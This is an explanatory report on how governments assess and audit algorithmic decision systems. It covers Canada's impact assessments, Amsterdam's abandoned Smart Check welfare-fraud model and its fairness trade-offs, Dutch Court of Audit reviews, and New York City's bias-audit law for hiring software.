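A critical report does not automatically stop a launch. The assistant deputy minister considers it, and the department can reject a recommendation if it explains why. The department must publish the report before the system goes into use, but if it has security, privacy or intellectual property concerns, it may instead publish a plain-language summary that it writes in consultation with the reviewer.

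### Two assessments and a review

Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), the department that runs the federal payroll, has published an assessment of an AI assistant for clearing a backlog of pay cases. The software gathers information and recommends steps to a compensation agent, who decides the case. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* lists the points for each answer, so outsiders can see where the score comes from. The project gets 3 points because it is under intense public scrutiny, 3 because its clients are particularly vulnerable, and 4 because the system makes assessments that require judgement.

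Some of the answers are open to challenge. The department gives the system's effect on people's economic interests the lowest rating, although the cases concern whether public servants receive the right pay. It justifies this partly by noting that the prototype uses synthetic data. It rates the effect on health and well-being as moderate, but it explains this by saying that compensation agents would have less repetitive work and less stress. It leaves out the public servants waiting for their money. Publication lets readers spot these problems without access to the software.

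PSPC used an earlier version of the questionnaire. An older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page gives that version's maximum scores as 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation, so a department needed 37 mitigation points for the deduction. PSPC had exactly 37, which reduced its raw score from 54 to 46. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC, 2023) reported a lower raw score of 52 for a work-permit system but only 35 mitigation points, so the system got no deduction. That two-point difference in mitigation gave PSPC's pay assistant the lower final score despite its higher raw score. Both systems stayed at level II, so the difference had no practical effect.

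The immigration department has also published a summary of a peer review by data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry. They reviewed a system that sorts work-permit applications from people in the International Experience Canada programme. The system can automatically confirm that routine applicants are eligible. Officers then check whether those applicants are admissible to Canada, and make every final decision.

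IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* describes a review based on documents from the immigration department, including the AIA, the sorting rules and a plan for monitoring the system. The reviewers called the system highly accurate and had no significant concerns, though the summary gives no accuracy figure and describes no tests of their own. They did find two weaknesses: the department had not made clear who would audit the system after launch, or how it would stop officers from being less strict with applicants the software had already approved.

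The department replied that staff would fully reassess a random sample of applications twice a week, and that it had assigned responsibility for monitoring. It also kept the sorting rules out of the user manual, so that officers would be less likely to defer to them. The review led to concrete changes that a self-scored questionnaire alone had not prompted. The summary gives no measure of whether the changes worked, such as the share of planted errors that officers catch.

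Other reviews also came from inside the federal government. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* for visitor-record applications includes a review summary by Shared Services Canada, the government's IT agency. Such reviewers probably have no stake in the immigration programme, but they work for the same government and may later need a review in return. The reviews also vary in scope. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) for its system that sorts visitor-visa applications warns that the published peer review "does not cover all considerations" related to the directive.

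Published records give only a rough idea of how many systems have had a review. Of six immigration and passport assessments on the Government of Canada's Open Government Portal, three carry the keyword "Peer Review", including one for facial recognition in the passport programme. A missing keyword does not prove that a department broke the rules, because a level I system needs no review and a department may have failed to tag the record.

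### Systems with no published assessment

A system can lawfully go without an assessment if it is still in testing, does not contribute to an administrative decision, or dates from before April 2020 and has not changed significantly since. This makes it hard for outsiders to tell an exempt system from one whose department has ignored the directive. The government compiled its first public register of AI systems in 2025 from published AIAs, access-to-information requests, answers to parliamentary questions and other records. The AIAs were evidently not a full inventory of federal AI, though many systems in such a register would fall outside the directive anyway.

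The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation paper and not an official position, listed peer review and the timing of AIA publication among the problems with the process. The 2023 amendment then required departments to publish both the assessment and at least a summary of the peer review before launch. The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* included verifying compliance as one of its aims. Officials proposed that, before launching each system, departments send the secretariat a summary of how it meets the directive. That would tell the secretariat which systems exist, but the summary would still be the department's own account.

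In a brief to Parliament, the immigration law firm Bellissimo Law Group called for legislation to require AIAs for all uses of AI, along with external audits backed by enforcement powers. An immigration official told a House of Commons committee (openparliament.ca) that the department's models comply with the directive and have also gone through legal, privacy and discrimination reviews. IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, adds that trained officers, not the department's tools, make every refusal.

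That reply is only partly reassuring, because sorting can affect who gets refused even if the software never refuses anyone. In its response to the work-permit review, the department acknowledged the risk that applicants without automated approval could face more refusals. Outsiders also cannot fully check the sorting, since IRCC said in its 2023 assessment that the rules may stay secret to protect the integrity of the immigration system.

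### What the score can establish

A completed AIA shows what a department was willing to state publicly about its system and who is accountable for it. Completing one can also make officials think about appeals or data quality while they can still change the design. Like Europe's fundamental rights impact assessments, an AIA cannot show that the answers are true or that a safeguard works. For example, a department can earn points for having an audit trail even if nobody reads it.

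Comparing scores over time is also risky because the government has changed the AIA's questions and scoring, as the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* describes. PSPC reported a raw score of 54, which was 43% of the old maximum but would be 32% of the current one, and the questions have changed since.

An outside check would be most useful where a few doubtful answers decide the level. A reviewer could rescore those answers at their higher values and see whether the level changes. The pay assistant's level probably would not change, because even without the mitigation deduction the system would need about ten more risk points to reach level III. The level is much less certain for a machine-learning system that helps manage the Employment Insurance workload. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for that system lists a score of 30 points, which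 put it at level I. The directive did not require an outside expert to check the answers at that level, but three more points would have put the system at level II and required a peer review.

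## Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam's welfare department chose a specific measure of fairness and tried to meet it, whereas Canada's directive requires bias testing but sets no result that a department has to reach. In 2019 the Amsterdam department began developing Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation. It ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023 but stopped that November because it could not rule out discrimination.

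The city had good reason to be careful. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm's risk profiles, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants.

Much of the public evidence about Smart Check comes from an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* and the newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The reporters told the story in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) and explained their analysis in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

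### The model

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can refer the application to investigators. The investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. According to the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's initial review. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a higher share of them finding errors. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 residents from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

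The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see why an application scored high. It had 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

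After the model flagged a case, one employee checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated and a third made the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register (a public list of government algorithms).

The training data had two weaknesses. First, the model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could learn the investigators' habits, and the city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. Second, more than half of the training cases carried that label, whereas caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of welfare recipients. A model trained on such data is likely to flag too many people unless someone adjusts its threshold.

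### Who reviewed it

The city carried out a data protection impact assessment, a human rights assessment and a broader AI impact assessment. It drew on the framework that the Netherlands Court of Audit uses for national government algorithms. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, which had a €35,000 contract, approved the project. The city also consulted the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam.

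The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 members that included benefits recipients and people from groups that represented them, opposed Smart Check. City staff presented the system to the council in the autumn of 2021, and after two more meetings the council concluded in March 2022 that the city should stop. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected that inputs such as year of birth were discriminatory, that the use of personal data was out of proportion to the problem, and that the public had no democratic control over the algorithm.

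On proportionality, the council argued that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. That figure understates what the model was looking for, which included honest mistakes that could leave someone in debt. But the objection does not depend on the exact figure, because it concerned whether a small number of fraudulent or mistaken applications justified scoring every applicant, which no bias test could determine.

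In response, the developers dropped age and some other inputs but continued the project. The people the model would score could therefore change its design but not stop it. The elected city council had even less influence at this stage, because its members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city informally for nearly two years, also objected, warning that correcting the model's bias against migrants as a group could leave it unfair to migrant women, or to those in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect. Smaller groups contain fewer cases to measure, so a test that is adequate for men and women may be useless for them.

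### Choosing a measure of fairness

*The Fairness Handbook* (City of Amsterdam, 2022) includes a decision tree, developed at the University of Chicago, for choosing a fairness measure. One question in the tree is whether an intervention helps or harms people. Investigations can harm them, so developers who follow the tree look at false positives, which here are applications that the model flagged although they did not warrant investigation. The developers then choose whether to measure false positives as a share of everyone in a group, only those flagged, or only those who had done nothing wrong.

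Amsterdam measured wrongful flags as a share of all applicants in each group. Lighthouse calls this the false positive share. A model is fair by this measure if the share is the same for every group. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Lighthouse published results for the first version of the model that show how much depends on this choice.

| Measure | What it asks | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
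|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | What share of all applicants does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share (the city's choice) | What share of all applicants does it wrongly flag? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | What share of applicants with nothing to investigate does it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | What share of its flags are wrong? | 39.60% | 33.33% |

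Non-Dutch applicants fare worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the fourth. The measures are tied together by simple arithmetic. With S as the false positive share, F as the flag rate, D as the false discovery rate, R as the false positive rate and w as the share of applications that warrant investigation,

S = F × D

S = R × (1 − w).

If S is the same for two groups, R has to differ when w differs, and D has to differ when F differs.

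The published rates imply that about 530 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants and 403 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate. If the developers adjusted the model until it wrongly flagged 137 people in each group of 1,000, it would satisfy the city's measure perfectly. But it would flag 26% of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate and 34% of the non-Dutch ones. If it then flagged 346 Dutch and 450 non-Dutch applicants in total, about 40% of the Dutch flags and 30% of the non-Dutch flags would be wrong, a wider gap than before the adjustment.

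A model that never made a mistake would avoid most of this conflict because all three error measures would be zero, though its flag rates would still differ. Real models make mistakes, so somebody has to choose which measure to use. The city rejected the false discovery rate because it considered the measure too focused on the efficiency of predictions, which seems reasonable for a system that can lead to home visits by investigators. But an honest applicant might well prefer the false positive rate, and on that measure a non-Dutch applicant would still be worse off in the example.

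The decision tree also has a separate branch for developers who do not trust the labels in their data. This was a serious problem for Amsterdam. If past investigators judged non-Dutch applicants more harshly, the labels overstate wrongdoing in that group, and some of the people the model wrongly flagged would be counted as correct.

### Bias tests before the launch

The city tested the first version of the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

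The city then took the unusual step of applying the same test to its caseworkers. They were biased in the opposite direction, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals. Without this comparison, nobody could have said whether the model would do better or worse than the caseworkers.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data. They gave less weight to investigation-worthy cases where the applicant had a non-Western nationality and more weight to those where the applicant had a Western one, and did the reverse for the other cases. This weakened the link the model had learned between being investigation-worthy and any inputs correlated with nationality.

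The correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, which was the measure the city had chosen. Internal tests also showed the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But Lighthouse found that the gap in false discovery rates had grown substantially. The model had also become less fair to full-time parents, whom it already wrongly flagged more often than other applicants. The city later said its bias analysis did not include whether applicants had children.

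### The live pilot

The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023. Lighthouse found that the reweighted model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. The bias had reversed since the first test. The model also sent more applications to investigators than caseworkers had, and a flagged application was hardly more likely to warrant investigation than one a caseworker had picked.

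Lighthouse attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could easily have raised. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse does not settle on a cause.

The city's account is more favourable. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts contradict each other on false positives. Lighthouse's is easier to check because it published its data and code, but neither comparison is very strong. Lighthouse notes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, so the city no longer had human results to compare with the model's, though the Pulitzer Center article describes people reviewing the same applications in parallel. Assigning applications at random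 to the model or to a caseworker would have given a much clearer answer.

"Inconclusive" is a plausible verdict on the bias, because 1,600 applications is a small sample. Suppose, for illustration, that half came from women and that the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a relative gap of 22%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points, so chance alone could explain the gap. If both rates were twice as high, the interval for the same relative gap would just exclude zero.

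Lighthouse had the model and the code, but European data protection law prevented the city from sharing records of individual applicants. So the reporters wrote tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city returned totals for eight demographic characteristics. Staff could in principle have altered the numbers. Lighthouse saw no sign of this, but the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results, and some differences were too large to be rounding errors. The arrangement still gave outsiders far more information than the *Wall Street Journal* could get about TikTok from automated accounts, and other public bodies could copy it.

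In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. De Zwart had formally recommended this earlier in the month. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted about another year of testing but accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. The council agreed to the decision in April 2024.

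Groot Wassink required evidence that the model was fair before it could be used, so an unclear result was enough to stop it. But he wanted certainty that the city would prevent unwanted discrimination, which no sample could provide. In its handbook, the City of Amsterdam had told developers to agree bias thresholds with stakeholders, while admitting that no widely accepted method for setting them existed. A threshold fixed before the pilot, with a sample large enough to test it, would have made the decision less dependent on the political mood.

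The public register's entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still lists the claims from before the pilot, including that the model assesses applications better than staff do.

### Rotterdam's earlier model

Rotterdam had taken far less care. Between 2017 and 2021, the city gave welfare recipients a risk score and investigated those with the highest scores, according to *Rotterdam risk score*. In April 2021 the local audit office, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, published *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology"). It warned that inputs such as low literacy could bring in ethnic background indirectly and so expose some people to more checks. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, raised this warning in questions (Tweede Kamer, 2021). The city's executive accepted all the audit office's recommendations. The office's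 later follow-up was considerably milder, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*.

The audit office had warned that the model could be biased. In 2023 Lighthouse and the magazine *WIRED*, which had obtained the code, training data and model, measured its bias and found that it discriminated against women, parents and people who were not native Dutch speakers. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the model also took account of recipients' clothing. Rotterdam told the reporters that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

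The Pulitzer Center article credits the journalists with forcing Rotterdam to suspend the model. If the city last used it in 2021, the audit office's report was probably the cause, and its warning was enough to stop the model's use without any measurements. Residents learned from the journalists' measurements which groups the model had treated worse.

### Whether the process worked

One argument for Amsterdam's process is that the city tested the model without consequences for applicants, compared it with people, tried it on a limited number of real cases and stopped when the results were bad. Rotterdam used its model for years without a bias test. Amsterdam's project cost roughly €500,000 plus Deloitte's fee, which is modest compared with the harm a biased system could do over a decade.

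De Zwart thinks the city used every responsible-AI tool and still went ahead with a fundamentally bad idea. He considers it illegitimate to judge people by data on past behaviour when nobody can really predict what they will do. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, worried that the many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified. The city's handbook warns of a "solutionist trap", in which developers ask whether they can use machine learning before asking how to solve the problem. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

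The critics have the stronger case here. Groot Wassink stopped the pilot because of its results. If the figures for men and women had been equal, the city would presumably have kept Smart Check, with no better answer to the Participation Council's objection than it had in March 2022. The tests served their purpose, but the city council should have debated whether to score applicants at all before anyone spent years on the model.

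Stopping Smart Check did not make the system fair, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, regards the return to caseworkers as a decision in its own right, and one that avoided the question of human bias. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, and added that the Council's members had always said so.

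The city promised a report on bias among its staff but postponed it several times. Its 2024 draft letter to the council, *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, describes a planned pilot that would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks would show how often each group's cases contain errors, which neither the caseworkers' choices nor the model's training data could reveal.

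## The Netherlands Court of Audit's tests of government algorithms

Amsterdam based some of its checks on a framework that the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) had written for national government. The Court is a public audit office, which examines how the government spends money and carries out policy. Most countries have such an office, which typically has a task set by law, its own budget and the power to demand government records, and reports to parliament. The Court's board members hold office until a fixed retirement age, and only the Supreme Court can dismiss them.

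The Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) audits every ministry each year. Parliament then decides whether to discharge the minister, which means formally accepting the minister's account of the year. It can grant discharge only after receiving the Court's approval of the state's accounts, according to the Court's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026).

The Court chooses which algorithms to examine, unlike Canada's peer reviewers or a hired auditor, and it publishes its findings even if the audited organization disputes them.

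### The childcare-benefits scandal

The Court began this work while the childcare-benefits scandal was bringing down the government. From April 2013 the tax authority's benefits office used a model to score applications for the risk of errors. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as staffing allowed. The authorities penalised families on the strength of such scores, without proof of fraud, according to Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022). The model cannot explain every case, since one mother Politico interviewed received her repayment demand in 2012, before the model came into use.

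The data protection authority found that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The benefits office stopped using the model in July 2020, partly because its privacy assessment had not properly described the risks. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms* notes that earlier in 2020 a court had ruled against the legislation behind SyRI, another fraud-detection system.

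According to the Dutch technology magazine Computable, that study, published in January 2021, covered 86 algorithms, including the one used against benefit fraud. Audit offices had few guidelines for auditing algorithms, as the INTOSAI Journal's *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms* points out, so the Court wrote its own.

### The framework

The framework lists risks and attaches an audit question to each. Eight questions concern governance, 24 the model and its data, and 15 privacy. The rest cover IT controls, such as who can change the code. The Court covers a fifth theme, ethics, by marking which of these questions bear on four principles: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explainability and transparency.

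| Theme | Risk | Question | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Nobody has a current picture of the risks | Does the organisation weigh the risks at set times? | Principle of transparency |
| Model and data | The model puts some groups at a systematic disadvantage | Does the organisation ensure that its modelling choices create no bias? | Principle of fairness |
| Privacy | The organisation neglects its duty to assess privacy risks | Has it carried out a data protection impact assessment, if one is required? | EU data protection law |
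| Privacy | The system breaches the ban on discrimination | Do the data and model discriminate? | Dutch constitution; European Convention on Human Rights |
| IT controls | Someone has access without permission | Does the organisation change access rights when an employee leaves or changes jobs? | ISO/IEC 27002 and the government's security baseline |

Some questions, such as whether the organisation has enough expertise, have no specific law or principle listed beside them. The questions about bias set no limit on how much bias is acceptable, so they don't solve the threshold problem that the invented benefits office faced.

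Auditors rate each control as effective, partly effective or ineffective, and then rate the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control makes the risk high by default, but auditors can lower the rating if the context or another safeguard justifies it. An algorithm fails if the risk remains high on any key element. Rating the remaining risk requires a lot of judgement, so at least two people rated each algorithm in the 2022 audit, and the whole team then compared the ratings.

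### Nine algorithms

The Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) published that audit in 2022 as *Algoritmes getoetst* ("Algorithms tested"). The Court looked for algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and that it thought most likely to be used improperly. It also wanted a range of policy areas and techniques, and excluded pilots and discontinued systems.

Each organisation had to explain how it limited each risk and supply documents to support its answers. The auditors interviewed staff, sent their draft ratings back for comment, and revised them after reading the replies and any new documents. They were also able to inspect the models and could explain most of them in outline.

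| Organisation | What the algorithm helps to do | Result | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving licence agency | Judge medical fitness to drive | Pass | |
| Fine collection agency | Match traffic fines to addresses | Pass | |
| Inlichtingenbureau, a data-sharing body | Alert municipalities to welfare payments that need checking | Pass | |
| Enterprise agency | Assess claims for COVID-19 business support | Fail | IT controls |
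| Benefits office | Assess claims for housing benefit | Fail | IT controls |
| Social Insurance Bank | Assess claims for state pensions | Fail | IT controls |
| Migration directorate | Find out whether a foreign national is already registered | Fail | Outsourcing, IT controls |
| Police | Forecast where and when crime is likely | Fail | Bias checks, privacy, IT controls |
| Identity data agency | Check the quality of passport photos | Fail | Outsourcing, bias checks, privacy, IT controls |

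Three of the nine algorithms passed. IT controls failed most often. Six organisations did not know whether only authorised staff could see the data or change the algorithm. Three of the six failures were mainly about ordinary computer administration, and the Court had reported similar problems across government IT for years. An unauthorised change to the code could alter a decision about someone's pension, but weak IT controls have little to do with whether the algorithm is fair.

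The Court found that most of the organisations did not check for bias and often lacked the expertise to do so. It concluded that it could not rule out bias in some of the algorithms. The auditors relied on documents, interviews and what they saw during those interviews. Unlike Lighthouse in Amsterdam, they did not measure error rates for different groups, so they could not establish whether any of the algorithms discriminated.

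A pass also does not show how often errors occur. The fine collection agency had agreed on quality standards with the vehicle authority that supplied its data, and it regularly monitored performance and disruptions. These measures are good reasons to expect fines to reach the right people, but the Court did not report how many went to the wrong address.

All three algorithms that passed were technically simple, while both complex ones, the photo checker and the police forecasts, failed. None of the nine algorithms was both complex and able to make decisions by itself, so the audit did not test the combination that probably worries people most.

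### The passport-photo checker

The identity data agency used image-recognition software to help judge whether a photo was good enough for an identity document. An outside supplier developed and maintained the software, and the contract contained no clear terms about the algorithm. The agency did not know which features of a photo the software took into account and could not check whether it still worked as intended.

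The agency had not carried out a privacy assessment either. Organisations that had outsourced the work either gave the auditors no information about IT controls or could not show that the supplier's controls worked. Auditors' legal right to see an agency's records is of limited use when the agency never obtained those records.

The Court warned that the software might reject photos of people of certain nationalities more often. The agency could have checked this without the source code by running a few thousand acceptable photos of different groups through the software and comparing the rejection rates. Under its framework, the Court checks whether the organisation has done such work. It mainly recommended that agencies write their requirements into contracts and monitor whether suppliers meet them. That should prevent another black box, but current applicants would still not know whether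 the software treated them fairly.

### How the ministries responded

The state secretary for digitalisation called the verdict firm and promised to tackle the shortcomings. She also asked whether the six algorithms that had failed the independent audit could responsibly stay in use in the meantime. She concluded from assessments by the departments' own information officers and data protection or privacy officers that existing measures controlled the risks well enough for the time being.

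Several of the audited organisations rejected some or all of the findings. The Court replied that it had taken its requirements from existing laws and standards. It called the responses of the police and the migration directorate worrying and suggested that the responsible minister tell them to deal with the risks.

Parliament's digital affairs committee sent questions about the audit on 8 June 2022 and had to send a reminder in late September (Tweede Kamer, *Rappel*, 2022). The state secretary replied on 7 October (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2022).

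### The 2024 inventory

Two years later the Court asked 70 government organisations to list the AI systems they had used or tried out, and published the results in *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024). The organisations reported 433 systems, of which 120 were in use, 167 were experiments and 141 had ended. The status of the other five was unknown.

The Court found that 54% of the 287 AI systems in use or on trial had no demonstrable risk assessment. Organisations said they had assessed the risks of 132 of these systems, had not assessed 81, and did not know about the other 74. A third of the systems that organisations considered high-risk had no demonstrable assessment. Organisations also did not know whether 42 of the 120 systems in use met expectations. Some press coverage, including Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024), incorrectly applied the Court's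 share to all 433 systems, reporting that about half had not been properly assessed for dangers.

These figures may well be too favourable. The Court did not check the answers or the quality of the assessments, some of which were quick scans. It also noted that organisations have an incentive to rate their systems as low-risk, because the EU's AI Act places strict requirements on high-risk ones. Three organisations each put fingerprint-comparison software in a different risk category, though the Court said they might have been using it for different purposes.

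Only 22 of the 433 systems appeared in the public Algorithm Register. Not every system has to be listed, but the cabinet acknowledged in August 2025 that progress on registration was still insufficient, according to PrivacyWeb's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

### The police again

The Court has continued to test individual algorithms. In its May 2026 reports, it asked for improvements to an algorithm that customs officers use for export checks, and partly for that reason rated the government's export-control policy as mediocre (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS*, 2026).

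The Court of Audit also returned to the police to examine iTrechter, software that searches sensor data for suspicious behaviour. The audit focused on a team that works on motorways and other main transport routes. Cameras read the number plates of passing cars, and iTrechter compares the data with profiles of criminal behaviour. If it finds a match, officers decide whether to act. A match alone is not enough for them to use their police powers.

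The auditors tested 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. A public prosecutor has to approve each profile in advance, and no profile may run for longer than a year. But the police had not carried out the privacy assessment that the law requires for such large-scale use of personal data. The Court had criticised them in 2022 for the same omission with the crime forecasts. Their procedure for approving profiles also did not account for indirect discrimination, which can occur when innocent members of a group happen to behave in the way a profile describes.

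The motorway team did not record what its matches led to, so nobody could say how many matches officers had followed up or how often they had found anything. Without those figures, the police cannot show that the software is worth the intrusion, however carefully a prosecutor reviews each profile. The software was also so outdated that it could fail beyond repair, and the police had been planning to replace it for five years.

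### Skills and shared guidance

To audit algorithms, an audit office needs people who understand models as well as budgets. The Court started a digitalisation programme in 2021, partly to expand its digital and data-driven audit techniques, according to its *Geïntegreerd Verslag 2022* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2023). Local audit offices have fallen behind, and only a few of them study AI systems, and only sporadically, according to the *AI Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands Summer 2024* (2024).

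National audit offices share some of the work. The EUROSAI IT Working Group, which brings together European audit offices, has circulated the Dutch framework. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom have jointly written guidance, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*. With such guidance, an office does not need to invent its own questions, but it still needs specialists who can judge the answers.

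### What the Court cannot do

The Court examines three algorithms a year in its annual audits, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). At that rate, it would need 40 years to test all 120 AI systems in use in 2024. Testing only the 30 that organisations considered high-risk would take ten years, and the Court would have to trust the organisations' own ratings. The Court warns that the nine algorithms it tested in 2022 do not represent the whole government, because it chose risky ones.

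The Court's audits can also come too late. It selected the benefits office's discredited risk model for the 2022 audit, but had to drop it because the office had already stopped using the model, after seven years. Auditing pilot systems would let the Court find faults before they affect many people, but developers would still be changing the systems it was judging.

The Court also cannot order anyone to stop using an algorithm. It can lodge a formal objection over serious management problems, as it did at two ministries in 2025, according to its *Ministers reporting few results* (2025). Otherwise it relies on ministers to act and on parliament to press them. The data protection authority can ban an organisation from processing personal data, so it is better placed than the Court to make the police carry out the missing privacy assessment.

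## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Unlike the Netherlands Court of Audit, which cannot impose penalties, New York City can fine employers that use certain hiring software without an audit. Since July 2023, employers have needed a yearly "bias audit" of software that screens job applicants or staff seeking promotion. Employers, or the vendors that sell them the software, choose and pay the auditors.

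### Audits before the law

Some vendors paid for audits before any law required them. In 2020 HireVue, which sells software for video interviews, hired the consultancy O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA). ORCAA examined only the software's ready-made assessments for people at the start of their careers. It did not examine the analysis of candidates' faces, which had drawn the most criticism and which HireVue was abandoning. Readers of HireVue's January 2021 announcement could easily have taken the result for a verdict on all the company's products.

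Another vendor, pymetrics, scored applicants on how they played simple computer games. It gave Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University access to its source code and data, and they published their results in 2021. They checked whether the company tested its models for unequal selection rates before employers used them, and found that it did. They did not establish whether people who do well at the games also do well at the job.

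Pymetrics paid for its audit, and some of its employees co-wrote the paper reporting it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* classes the work as a collaborative audit, done by an outside team without safeguards against conflicts of interest. The payment and shared authorship support that description, but the researchers' agreement with the company was a real safeguard because it let them publish their findings whatever the outcome.

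### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar techniques to give people a score, category or recommendation, and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and wrote the detailed rules, which define "substantially assists or replaces" narrowly. Software meets that definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives its output more weight than any other criterion, or uses its output to overrule other conclusions.

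Suppose an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40%, an interview 40% and a writing test 20%. The score does not outweigh the interview, so the law does not apply unless the employer also uses the score to overrule other conclusions. If the employer raised the score's weight to 45% and cut the interview's to 35%, the software would need an audit.

The law covers early screening as well as final decisions, but only for people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion. An employer needs no audit to search a bank of CVs with software and decide whom to invite to apply, according to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The job must also have a link to the city, such as an office there where the employee works at least part of the time. A fully remote job counts if it is associated with an office in the city.

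An employer that the law covers has three main duties:

- It must make sure that an independent auditor has audited the tool within the past year.
- It must publish the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, the results, and the date it began using the tool.
- It must tell applicants and employees who live in the city, at least ten business days beforehand, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess.

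The notice must explain how applicants can request an alternative selection process, if one is available, but the rules state that employers do not have to offer one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes a right to "opt out" by requesting an alternative, which suggests that applicants gain more from the notice than they do.

Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe up to $44,000, plus any fines for missing notices. The employer is responsible even if it bought the tool from a vendor, though the vendor may arrange one audit for all its customers.

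### Who may be the auditor

The rules define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgement. They exclude anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. They also exclude anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or vendor or has a significant financial interest in either.

A public comment on *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, the City of New York's web page for the proposed rules, pointed out that the first draft did not require the auditor to be a separate legal entity, so an employer might have been able to audit itself. The department fixed this in its second draft.

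Other gaps remain. The ban on employment covers only the period of the audit, so someone who left the vendor last month could audit one of its tools, provided they had not worked on it. The rules do not limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, or specifically stop an auditor from selling that client advice on other matters.

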